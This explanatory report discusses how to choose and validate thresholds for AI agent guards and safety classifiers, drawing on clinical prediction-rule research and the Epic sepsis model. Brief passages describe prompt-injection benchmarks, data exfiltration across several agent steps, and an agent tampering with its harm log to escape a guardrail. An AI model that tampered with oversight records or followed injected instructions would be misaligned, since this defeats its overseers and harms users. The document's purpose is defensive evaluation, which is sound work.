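Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) argue in *G-CARB* that the unit of measurement should be the whole session. An agent can read a private certificate, copy part of it into a note and later email the note to an outsider. Each step may look harmless on its own. Even if the guard's designers correctly label the email as harmful, one leak among 20 actions is a per-action harm rate of only 5%.

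The test used recorded runs of two 14-billion-parameter models in AgentDojo, a benchmark where the data an agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. One guard stayed within its budget for harm per executed action, but at three of the four reported settings, the share of sessions with harm was the same as with no guard (13.3% at two settings and 22.5% at the third).

Guards calibrated on whole sessions kept the average share of harmful sessions below the budget, but under strict budgets they did so by stopping almost every session. Calibrating on sessions also requires more data, because each session counts as one data point however many actions it contains. With 492 calibration sessions, the smallest budget the formula allows is 1/493, or about 0.2%.

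### Harms too rare to collect

All of these calculations require examples of harm. For some harms, such as an agent helping to cause a catastrophe, nobody can or should collect 299 examples. A designer can instead learn what safe inputs look like and flag anything unusual. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on the internal activations of six models. Its two detectors reached AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 at separating safe from unsafe inputs, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on both kinds. With only safe examples, a designer can set such a detector's false-positive rate but cannot measure its sensitivity.

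*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using theories of how the world works instead of a sample of harms. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any action. The system starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it as data comes in. It rejects an action if any theory that is still plausible gives the action too high a probability of harm.

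To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *q* of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Current probability | Harm probability for the action | Fraction of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.1% | 100% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 16% |
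| C | 5% | 50% | 5% |

The average harm probability, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 4.1%, so a rule that applied a 5% limit to the average would allow the action. With *q* = 0.1, the system keeps A and B and uses the higher of their estimates, 10%, so it rejects the action. With *q* = 0.02, it also keeps C, which raises the estimate to 50%.

By the theorem, if *q* is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set for as long as the system runs. While it is in the set, the set's highest harm estimate is at least the true probability of harm. Unlike the conformal guarantees, this bound applies to each action separately and allows the data to change over time. A simpler version for independent data from a fixed distribution uses the single theory with the highest product of current probability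 and harm estimate. It holds only after enough data has come in, and it gives no figure for how much.

Both versions assume that the true theory is on a finite or countably infinite list and that its prior probability isn't zero. The system must also calculate the theories' probabilities exactly, and harm must be a yes-or-no event to which each theory assigns a probability. In practice, nobody knows the true theory's prior, so nobody can check that *q* is small enough.

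The experiments used a game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 turns. Each option pays a random reward, and the game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a limit. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a guarantee with 95% confidence requires *q* to be below about 0.00005. When *q* was close to zero, the rule rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. When *q* was close to 1, the rule rarely rejected anything and the game often exploded. For values in between, it performed about as well as a rule that used the average harm probability, with sometimes fewer and sometimes more explosions.

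Bengio and colleagues also tested a rule that used the true theory. It still allowed many explosions with a 10% limit on the risk of each action, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Even with a correct bound on each action's risk, the designer still has to choose a limit low enough for the whole session.

The paper leaves the process for generating information about harm to future work. Its open problems include how to keep the rule from being far too cautious and how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic about the calculation because more computing power can improve estimates of these probabilities even without more data.

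Computing power would not fix a faulty record of harm, however. If a log has always been accurate, the theories "this action causes harm" and "the log will record harm" fit the data equally well. If an agent then corrupted the log, the second theory would begin to fit the data better, and under that theory an unrecorded harm doesn't count. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating tampering as a harm in itself, so that the system can try to block the first attempt. They leave open how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit errors in a neural network's estimates of risk.

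## The cases from which a rule is derived

To calculate a sensitivity or a total cost of errors, a designer needs recorded actions labelled as harmful or acceptable. Medical researchers choose a rule using a set of labelled cases called the derivation cohort. A threshold that stops 95% of the harmful actions in the cohort will do about as well in use only if the cohort resembles the agent's ordinary work, the labels are right, and the designer hasn't fitted the threshold to chance patterns in the sample.

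### Defining the cohort

*Risk stratification of adult emergency department syncope patients* (Thiruganasambandamoorthy, Stiell and colleagues, 2014) describes a plan for deriving a rule about people who have fainted. Most of them have nothing seriously wrong, but a few have a condition that could kill them within weeks.

The plan fixes four things in advance. The unit is the patient, and each patient enters the study only once. The outcome is any event on a fixed list, such as death, a dangerous heart rhythm or a major bleed, within 30 days of leaving the emergency department. Two doctors decide whether such an event occurred, and a third settles disagreements. Staff at six hospitals screen patients consecutively and exclude some groups, such as people who fainted because of a head injury.

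The designer of an agent rule has to make the same decisions. If the rule governs a coding agent's file deletions, the unit could be one proposed deletion, because the rule applies to each deletion separately. (A limit on harm per session needs whole sessions as units.) The outcome could be that the user, on learning what the file contained, says within 30 days that they didn't want to lose it. Two engineers could label each case after asking the user. The cohort could be every deletion the agent proposed in one month, including those nobody complained about.

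The cases used to derive a threshold should exclude deletions that a flat prohibition already blocks, because the threshold never decides them. Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues criticise all nine earlier fainting studies for the similar mistake of including patients whose serious condition was already evident in the emergency department. This biased the resulting rules towards obvious cases and made them perform poorly on new patients.

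The cohort also needs enough harmful cases. The fainting study planned for 5,000 patients because the researchers expected 2.5% of them, or 125, to have a serious outcome. A common rule of thumb requires ten such patients for each finding in the final rule. An agent rule with a ready-made score has only a threshold to set, so it easily meets that requirement. Showing high sensitivity is harder and takes 59 or 299 harmful cases, depending on which of the targets discussed earlier is used. Anthropic used 52 recorded actions for the classifier in Claude Code. Obra, Singh and colleagues examined 690 clinical rules in *Systematic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* and found that derivation cohorts ranged from 5 to 490,768 people, with a median of 853.

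### Labelling the outcomes

In the fainting study, the doctors who judge outcomes don't know the findings that the rule may use. A doctor who knew that a patient had an abnormal heart tracing might read a later, ambiguous event as a dangerous rhythm, and the tracing would then look like a better predictor than it is. An engineer labelling an ambiguous deletion may likewise mark it acceptable after seeing a confidence score of 0.97, so labellers shouldn't see the scores. The score must not use anything that happened after the agent proposed the action, because a deployed guard won't have that information.

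In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) built a guard that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. They met the second condition by cutting off each recorded session just before the proposed action. Two language models labelled the action from the same shortened record, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked every label in the test set. But these labels reflect what a careful reader would have decided at the time rather than the action's outcome. If deleting the only copy of some credentials looks harmless in the record, the labellers and the guard can both approve it, and the loss is never counted as a miss.

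Labellers also need to agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleading when harm is rare, so researchers use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two engineers label 1,000 deletions and each marks ten as harmful, with only five in common. They agree on 99.0% of the deletions, but two people who each marked ten at random would be expected to agree on 98.02%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.49. Thiruganasambandamoorthy and colleagues have a second doctor examine about 10% of patients independently, and they consider a finding for the rule only if its kappa is at least 0.6. Disagreement about the outcome is a worse problem than disagreement about a finding, because the designer can drop a finding but needs the outcome.

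Small labelling errors also have a larger effect when harmful actions are rare. The hypothetical rule from the first section stopped 80 of 100 harmful actions and 1% of the 99,900 acceptable ones. If labellers recognise all 100 harmful actions but also mislabel 0.5% of the acceptable ones at random, about 500 acceptable actions get the label "harmful". The rule stops about 5 of those, so its measured sensitivity is 85 out of 600, or 14%, instead of 80%. Rechecking every action labelled harmful would correct most of this error with little extra work.

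When the labeller is a language model, its errors may match the guard's. If both models treat "clean up" as covering every file in a directory, the labeller will mark as correct the same bad deletions that the guard allows, and the guard's measured sensitivity will be too high. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 steps of a household-task simulation as correct or incorrect. It was also one of the larger models to which the agent could hand a decision. Its labels may be a fair guide to when it would have acted differently, but they are weaker evidence of whether a step was wrong. A designer who uses a model as the labeller can have people label a random sample of the same cases and report the kappa between their labels and the model's.

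### Cases that are too easy

A quick way to build a cohort is to collect blatant attacks from one source and routine actions from another. Medical researchers call this a case-control design. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that such studies tend to compare the sickest patients with the healthiest controls, which inflates sensitivity and specificity. They also leave out conditions that look like the disease. For an agent, the missing cases would include acceptable actions that look alarming, such as deleting a folder called "backup" at the user's request.

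Suppose a guard stops 99% of blatant harms but only 60% of subtle ones, and wrongly stops 0.5% of routine actions but 20% of acceptable ones that look alarming. A designer who tests it on a cohort of only blatant harms and routine actions would measure a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If 70% of the harms in ordinary use are subtle and 10% of acceptable actions look alarming, the guard's sensitivity there is about 72% and its false-positive rate about 2.5%.

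Many agent cohorts contain synthetic harms because real ones are rare and dangerous to produce. The main risk of synthetic harms is that a guard learns the style of whoever wrote them. A language model writing a malicious request may use words such as "bypass" that a real user with a bad idea wouldn't. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by generating tasks that mix routine, ambiguous and unacceptable steps, so the style of a task reveals little about the right label for any one step. One example of an ambiguous case is a request that matches two files with the same name. Even so, a language model wrote the tasks, so the proportions of subtle and blatant harm come from the model rather than from real cases.

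### Outcomes that nobody observes

Once a rule is in use, it changes which outcomes its designers can observe. The hypothetical rule stopped 1,079 actions, and nobody knows for certain what those would have done. Of the actions that ran, 20 were harmful. A designer who used only these observed outcomes would calculate the rule's sensitivity as zero, because every harmful action among them is one the rule missed. The designer can use the log to find out what a stricter threshold would have caught, but not what a more lenient one would have let through. Medical researchers call this problem partial verification bias. It arises in hospitals because doctors decide which patients to send for the definitive test partly based on earlier results.

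Filling in the missing labels by a different method creates another bias, differential verification. Suppose reviewers examine every stopped action and correctly identify the 80 harmful ones, while an action that ran counts as harmful only if a user complains. If users complain about 5 of the 20 harmful actions that ran, the measured sensitivity is 80 out of 85, or 94%, though the true figure is 80%. Harms that take time to appear make this bias worse. Obra and colleagues found that about a quarter of clinical rules rely on following patients over time, and that poorer patients may be harder to reach. Similarly, a company with good audit logs is more likely than a hobbyist to discover that an agent leaked a password.

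To reduce both biases, the designer can replay stopped actions in an isolated copy of the system, or have reviewers judge stopped and executed actions by the same standard without knowing which were which. Labelling every action would be expensive, but medical researchers have a way to use a sample without distorting the results. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* (Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2008) describes a study of 1,295 consecutive patients who might have a blood clot in the leg. Ultrasound scans of all the patients found clots in 289. The researchers kept all 289 and drew random samples from the other 1,006, taking one to four for each patient with a clot.

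When a sample contained 289 of the 1,006 patients without clots, each was counted as 3.48 people. With these weights, the share of positive blood tests that were correct was 0.30 in the typical sample, the same as in the full group. An ordinary case-control study can't achieve this because nobody knows what fraction of the relevant population its controls represent.

This design saves money when the outcome is known for everyone and the test is expensive. For agents the reverse is usually true, since a score is cheap to compute and a reliable label is expensive. A designer can still use the weighting by labelling all 1,079 stopped actions and, say, a random 1% of the 98,921 that ran. But there is an 82% chance that this sample contains none of the 20 missed harms, which would make the estimated sensitivity 100%. If it contains exactly one, that one is counted as 100, and the estimate falls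 to 80 out of 180, or 44%. Sampling more heavily among actions that only just passed the threshold helps if the missed harms are concentrated there, but harmful actions with high confidence scores would still be hard to find.

### How much these flaws distort medical results

Ban, Emparanza and colleagues (2016), in *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation*, estimated the size of such distortions from 287 validation studies found through 15 systematic reviews. They measured each rule's performance by its diagnostic odds ratio, the odds that the rule flags a patient with the condition divided by the odds that it flags a patient without it. The hypothetical agent rule's ratio is (80/20)/(999/98,901), or 396. The researchers compared studies of the same rule that differed in design, adjusting for the other design features.

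| Feature of the study | Odds ratio multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control design | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.3 |
| Differential verification | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| Fewer than 100 patients with or without the outcome | 1.9 | 1.2 to 3.1 |

If a study of the agent rule overstated its odds ratio by a factor of two, the true sensitivity at the same false-positive rate would be 67% instead of 80%. Ban and colleagues give a medical example, a small case-control study of criteria for rheumatoid arthritis that reported 90% for both sensitivity and specificity. Correcting for its size and design would reduce each figure to about 81%, and the probability that a flagged patient with a 10% starting risk has arthritis would fall from 50% to 32%. These flaws were common among the studies, of which 19% used a case-control design and 87% were too small.

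This evidence is weaker than the table suggests. When two other researchers reclassified 78 of the studies, they agreed with the original classification no better than chance on verification (kappa 0.00) and barely better on the feature that includes case-control design (0.05), though agreement on sample size was higher (0.64). Random misclassification usually hides a real effect rather than creating a false one, but with a kappa of zero, it is unclear what the verification result measures. A small sample doesn't in itself make a fixed rule look better on average, so the sample-size result may instead reflect which small studies get published.

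In addition, these studies validated existing rules rather than deriving new ones. The same flaws should do at least as much damage in a derivation cohort, where they can distort the threshold as well as the estimate of its performance, but Ban and colleagues didn't measure that. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a separate review of 184 test accuracy studies, by Lijmer and colleagues, in which case-control designs overstated performance about threefold, so the finding on case-control design is more credible than the other two.

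### Why the best threshold on a sample looks too good

Even with perfect labels, the cases used to choose a threshold overstate its performance, as the earlier example of a 95% target showed. The popular method of maximising Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate) has the same problem. A score with no information has a true J of zero at every threshold, so any positive maximum found in the sample is due to chance.

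Suppose a designer assigns random scores to ten harmful and ten acceptable actions, then picks the threshold with the highest J. Every ordering of the 20 actions is equally likely, and the probability that the best J is at least *d*/10 is

C(20, 10 − *d*)/C(20, 10)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For *d* = 5, this is 15,504/184,756, or about 8%. So about one time in twelve, the designer will find a threshold on random numbers that looks at least as good as one that stops eight of the ten harmful actions and only three of the acceptable ones. On average, the best J is 0.23. With 100 actions of each kind it is still 0.08, and with 1,000 of each it is 0.03.

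The threshold looks good because the designer placed it where harmful actions happened to cluster on one side. New actions will cluster elsewhere.

A useful score is less affected, because its real signal limits where the best threshold can fall. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect with real questionnaires. They treated 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression, as an entire population. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sample sizes and chose the threshold with the highest J in each sample.

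| People in the sample | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

Average specificity was within one point of the true value, probably because the samples contained about nine times as many people without depression. The thresholds also varied. Levis and colleagues cite an earlier test of this kind on a postnatal depression questionnaire, in which the best threshold ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 people and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000. Two teams with equally good data could therefore choose very different thresholds and each believe that its users needed a special one.

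### Bootstrapping and splitting by session

A designer can use bootstrapping to estimate this optimism without collecting new cases. The designer draws cases at random from the cohort, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the sample is as large as the cohort. Some cases appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The designer repeats the whole derivation on this sample, including the choice of threshold, then applies the resulting rule to the original cohort. The drop in performance from the sample to the cohort is one estimate of the optimism. The designer averages this drop over many samples (the fainting study plans 1,000) and subtracts the average from the original rule's performance on the cohort. If that rule had a sensitivity of 92% and the average drop was 5 percentage points, the corrected estimate would be 87%.

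Bootstrapping has to repeat every step that used the labels. If the designer chose the best of four scores, that choice has to be made again on each bootstrap sample. Bootstrapping is a form of internal validation, so it estimates how the rule would do on more cases from the same source. It can't reveal that the labels are wrong or that the harms are too obvious, because every sample has the same faults.

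The alternative is to set some cases aside for testing. For an agent, the designer has to set aside whole sessions, not single actions. Suppose an agent deletes 12 log files in a row because it has misunderstood a request. If eight of these deletions go into the derivation cohort and four into the test set, the test cases are near copies of cases the designer has already used. Bootstrapping has the same problem, so the designer should resample sessions instead of actions. If many sessions share a task, the designer should keep them all together.

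Chen and colleagues' dataset shows how easily such overlap can occur. They generated 4,575 records from 861 tasks, about five per task, and put 15% of the records in the test set. They describe splitting the data by record and don't mention keeping each task's records together. If the split was random, a test record from a five-record task had a 99.9% chance of sharing its task with at least one training record. The guard's 91% accuracy on that test set could then partly reflect familiarity with the tasks. They also held out an entire email service, which avoids the problem. Accuracy there was 85%, although some of that drop must come from the unfamiliar service.

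### How recent AI papers choose thresholds

Four recent papers use quite different methods to choose their thresholds. Piatrashyn and colleagues' agent uses a small model by default and hands a step to a larger one when the small model's confidence is too low. If Chen and colleagues' guard doesn't refuse an action, it executes the action when the probability of "execute" relative to "ask" reaches the threshold.

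The other two apply to answers and evidence more than to actions. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) presents Chain-of-Self-Questioning, in which a model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average is high enough. *Catching Contamination Before Generation* (Noël, 2025) proposes a "kill switch" for agents that retrieve documents. The switch computes a number from the pattern of attention between words inside the model and rejects a document if that number suggests the document contradicts the statement being tested.

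| Paper | Data used to choose the threshold | Basis for the choice | Test on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piatrashyn and colleagues | 100 calibration episodes | About 5 calls to the larger model per episode | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | The 1,436 test records | Lowest sum of two error rates | A second run chose the threshold on separate data |
| Şenol | The 817 test questions | One of five values from 0.50 to 0.90 | 300 questions from another dataset |
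| Noël | About 20 labelled pairs | Youden's J | None reported |

None of the four starts from a tolerated miss rate or a stated penalty for error. Piatrashyn and colleagues come closest to a clear target, with a budget of five calls to the larger model. They try every confidence value seen in the calibration episodes and keep the one that brings the number of calls closest to five. This needs no labels, so labelling errors can't affect it. They used GPT-5.2's labels only to decide which confidence score to use. But the procedure would pick the same threshold whether the steps just above it were mostly right or mostly wrong. It suits their purpose of saving money, and in the household simulation the agent matched the larger model's success rate while handing over only about 15% of steps. They acknowledge that they calibrated with the small model acting alone, and that its confidence changes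 once the larger model takes some of the steps.

Minimising the sum of two error rates, as Chen and colleagues did, is close to maximising Youden's J. Either method treats one percentage point of one error rate as exactly as bad as one point of the other. The relative weight of a single mistake therefore depends on how common each kind of case is, rather than on anyone's choice. In Chen and colleagues' test set, where "execute" and "ask" cases are about equally common, running an action that needed a question counts about as much as asking one needless question. If only one action in 1,000 needed a question, running that action would count about as much as asking 1,000 needless questions.

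Chen and colleagues write that operators will have to set the threshold by hand for each deployment. For their main results, they used 0.68, the value that did best on the test set, with 5.1% needless questions and 5.0% missed ones. They then reran the procedure with separate development data, which gave a threshold of 0.65 and almost identical error rates on the test set, 4.6% and 5.1%. The total is higher for 0.68, which was supposed to give the lowest possible total, so the two runs must have used differently trained models. The check still makes it unlikely that choosing the threshold on the test set made the main results look much better.

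Their thresholds for individual services are less certain. The best value was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system, and the researchers attribute the variation to differences in risk. But each service has only about 60 to 170 test records if the split was even, and with so few records the best threshold can change a lot by chance, as it did in the questionnaire samples.

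With only five candidate thresholds and 11 models, Şenol was less likely to pick a threshold that did well by chance. All five reduced the share of questions answered wrongly, so the claim that the method helps doesn't depend on which one was chosen, though the size of the benefit does. At 0.90, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of questions to 8.9%, a reduction of about a third, while at 0.80 they fell only to 10.5%. Şenol calls 0.90 prespecified but also describes evaluating all five values before selecting it. On 300 questions from another dataset, a threshold of 0.90 reduced wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4%, which is better evidence than the original comparison because those questions weren't used to choose the threshold.

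Noël's procedure has the least support. It uses twenty pairs, about as many cases as the random-score example, and Noël concedes that so few may not capture the diversity of real use. The 118 test statements follow templates, such as one in which a person lives in a town and the town is on the coast, and Noël says the threshold would need recalibrating for natural conversation.

Twenty pairs could be enough if the averages were as far apart as the paper reports, about 0.52 for supported statements and 0.05 for contradicted ones, because almost any threshold between them would work. But the paper also gives the average difference for the same model as 0.035. The two published cut-offs, 0.30 for accepting a document and 0.15 for rejecting it, are too far apart to both fit within a gap that small.

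## External validation: whether the threshold holds on new data

External validation applies the unchanged rule to labelled cases from a new source. It tests whether the same threshold stops a similar share of harmful actions there and interrupts a similar share of acceptable ones. A company that installs the rule elsewhere needs to know this for its own users and tasks, but bootstrapping and held-out sessions only estimate how well the rule would do on more cases from the source used to derive it.

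### Four kinds of validation

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between internal and external validation. Internal validation tests a rule on the patient population it came from, while external validation tests it on new patients. The new patients may come from the same hospital at a later date (temporal validation) or from a different place (geographical validation). Medical researchers also use the term "domain validation" for testing the rule on a different kind of patient or in a different setting, for example when a rule developed on hospital patients is tested on people visiting their family doctor.

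Suppose a company derives a threshold for its coding agent's file deletions from sessions recorded in March. The agent equivalents would be:

| Kind | In medicine | For the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Other patients from the derivation cohort | Other March sessions at the same company |
| Temporal | Later patients at the same hospital | The company's June sessions, with the same agent |
| Geographical | Patients at other hospitals | Sessions at another company that uses the agent for similar work |
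| Domain | A different kind of patient or setting | Deletions in a different kind of task, such as managing email |

The term "geographical" doesn't suit software well, because distance matters less than working practices. The same deletion can be harmless at a company that backs up every folder nightly and ruinous at one that never does.

A rule that passes an easier test may still fail a harder one. In a small domain validation, for example, Chen and colleagues' guard was less accurate on an email service kept out of training. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran this kind of test 13 times. They built models that predict whether a guard's decisions are right, each time leaving one of 13 publicly available safety datasets out of training and testing on it. On 10 or 11 of the 13 datasets, the models that learned from ten examples in a prompt did better than trusting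 every decision by one guard. For another guard, they did so on only 6 to 8. A researcher who held out a single dataset could therefore have reported success or failure, depending on the dataset.

According to Van Calster and colleagues, results change between settings because patients differ, measurements differ, and both change over time. In a study of ovarian tumours, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because some clinicians asked more thoroughly and partly because they disagreed about what counted.

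An agent's score is the measurement, and a small change in wording can alter it. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested how seven models judged whether images, some with an accompanying request, were unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings. An input that scores 0.85 under one wording could easily score 0.60 under another.

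### Freezing the rule before the test

Along with the threshold, testers therefore have to fix the version of the model that produces the score, its exact prompt, any formula that converts the raw score to a probability, the definition of a harmful action, and what the agent does when there is no score. They should write all of this down before anyone sees how the new cases turned out.

Suppose a rule with a target sensitivity of 95% stops only 90 of 100 harmful actions at a new company. If the testers then raise the confidence threshold until the rule stops 95, they have used those 100 cases to derive the threshold, so reporting 95% would tend to overstate the rule's performance. They should report 90%, adjust the rule if necessary, and test the new version on other cases.

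Reporting only the AUC also leaves the threshold untested on new data, because the AUC is the same whatever threshold the rule uses.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A well-known recent failure of external validation in medicine involves a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, built the model to score each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before it had an adequate independent test.

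In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test. They compared the scores the model produced during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with the patients' outcomes, using an alert threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alerted | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model did not alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

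Epic's sepsis prediction model had a sensitivity of 33% and a false-positive rate of 17%. Only 12% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Re-examining patients at every score above 6 to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours would have required 109 examinations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

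The model added little to what doctors already knew. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. But a higher threshold could only have reduced the sensitivity, which was already just 33%. The underlying problem was that the model ranked patients poorly, with an AUC of 0.63 compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

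*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), attributes the gap to differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic's developers counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one.

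The fall in AUC therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what the model had to predict, and the study doesn't separate their effects. The stricter definition still seems right for judging usefulness, since a warning has little value once the doctor has started treatment. A guard for an agent could similarly look more useful than it is if the agent had already asked the user about many of the actions the guard stops.

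Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* puts the AUCs from external validations of the model between 0.47, which is worse than chance, and 0.83. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. At two county emergency departments that also used a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 4.9% of visits and 31% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, compared with 18% and 12% at Michigan. (Emergency visits are shorter than hospital stays, so the score has fewer chances to reach 6.)

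In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that uses a different algorithm and that each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For each system, the study found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

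| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate at that score | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but a threshold copied from one hospital could perform very differently at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Part of the variation between sites probably comes from local tuning, which in effect gives each health system its own model. Wong and colleagues picked these thresholds after seeing the data, so the table compares the sites but doesn't test a threshold fixed in advance. They advise every hospital to validate the model locally. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still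 using the first version.

### Thresholds that don't transfer between AI datasets

The first Epic model often ranked patients badly. A score can also rank cases as well as before in a new setting while its threshold stops working, as several AI papers from 2026 show. Most of the guards in these papers score danger instead of confidence, so, like Epic's model, they flag whatever scores above the threshold.

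In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues studied detectors that use a language model's internal activity to spot users trying to get around its safety training. They set each threshold on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection, then counted false alarms on 500 harmless prompts typed by real users. Weng and colleagues set thresholds on one benchmark of unsafe images and applied them to another.

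In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guard for email agents that flags replies containing too much text from stored emails. Xiao fixed the method for choosing the threshold before collecting any data, then applied it to 192 legitimate replies from each of two language models. Xiao then tested the threshold on 192 new replies from each model, which answered differently worded requests and drew on records in a different format.

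In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise hazardous requests about images and applied the thresholds from each of two benchmarks to the other.

| | Target false-positive rate | Rate on data from the same source | Rate on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector on four models | 5% | about 5% (one model) | 11.6% to 27.2% |
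| Weng and colleagues, average of seven models | 5% | 5.4% to 6.0% | 16.2% to 17.4% |
| Xiao, first language model | under 2% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Xiao, second language model | under 2% | 0% | 35.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first direction | 5% | 2.2% to 6.7% | 1.7% to 13.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, second direction | 5% | 2.2% to 6.7% | 55.0% to 79.5% |

The thresholds came close to or beat their targets on data from the same source, so internal validation would not have revealed a problem. In an earlier run in Xiao's work, for example, the calibration and test replies shared request templates, and the calibrated threshold produced no false alarms on the test replies.

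Chance explains some of these differences, but not most. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that with only 200 calibration prompts, a threshold meant to give a 5% rate could by chance give one as high as about 9%, but most of their results were higher still. Xiao's 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template tend to trigger the guard together, the sample behaves more like 24 independent cases, and zero false alarms in 24 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. Chance could then explain the 7.8%, but not the 35.9%.

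The remaining differences come from the calibration data. The detector in the table learned what normal prompts look like partly from the curated collection that also supplied the calibration prompts. Those prompts therefore got unusually low danger scores, which made the threshold too low for ordinary users. Thresholds transferred more reliably between two collections of real users' prompts, though still not exactly. At the email guard's default threshold, nearly all the false alarms were on replies that quoted an email or reused its text at the user's request. Its false-positive rate in an office would depend on how often people make such requests.

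Tehabsim and colleagues' detector still ranked prompts well, with average AUCs between 0.91 and 0.96 on the four models. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of good ranking with a bad threshold in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* They took guards built to detect unsafe content and used them to detect breaches of regulations, such as keeping personal data for too long. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value.

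| Guard | AUC | F1 at its own threshold | F1 after resetting on ten labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Someone who tried Qwen3Guard only at its own threshold would have concluded that it couldn't do this job, although it ranked the cases well. The improvements for the two weaker guards mean less than they seem to, because flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.67 if half the cases were breaches, as the use of pairs suggests.

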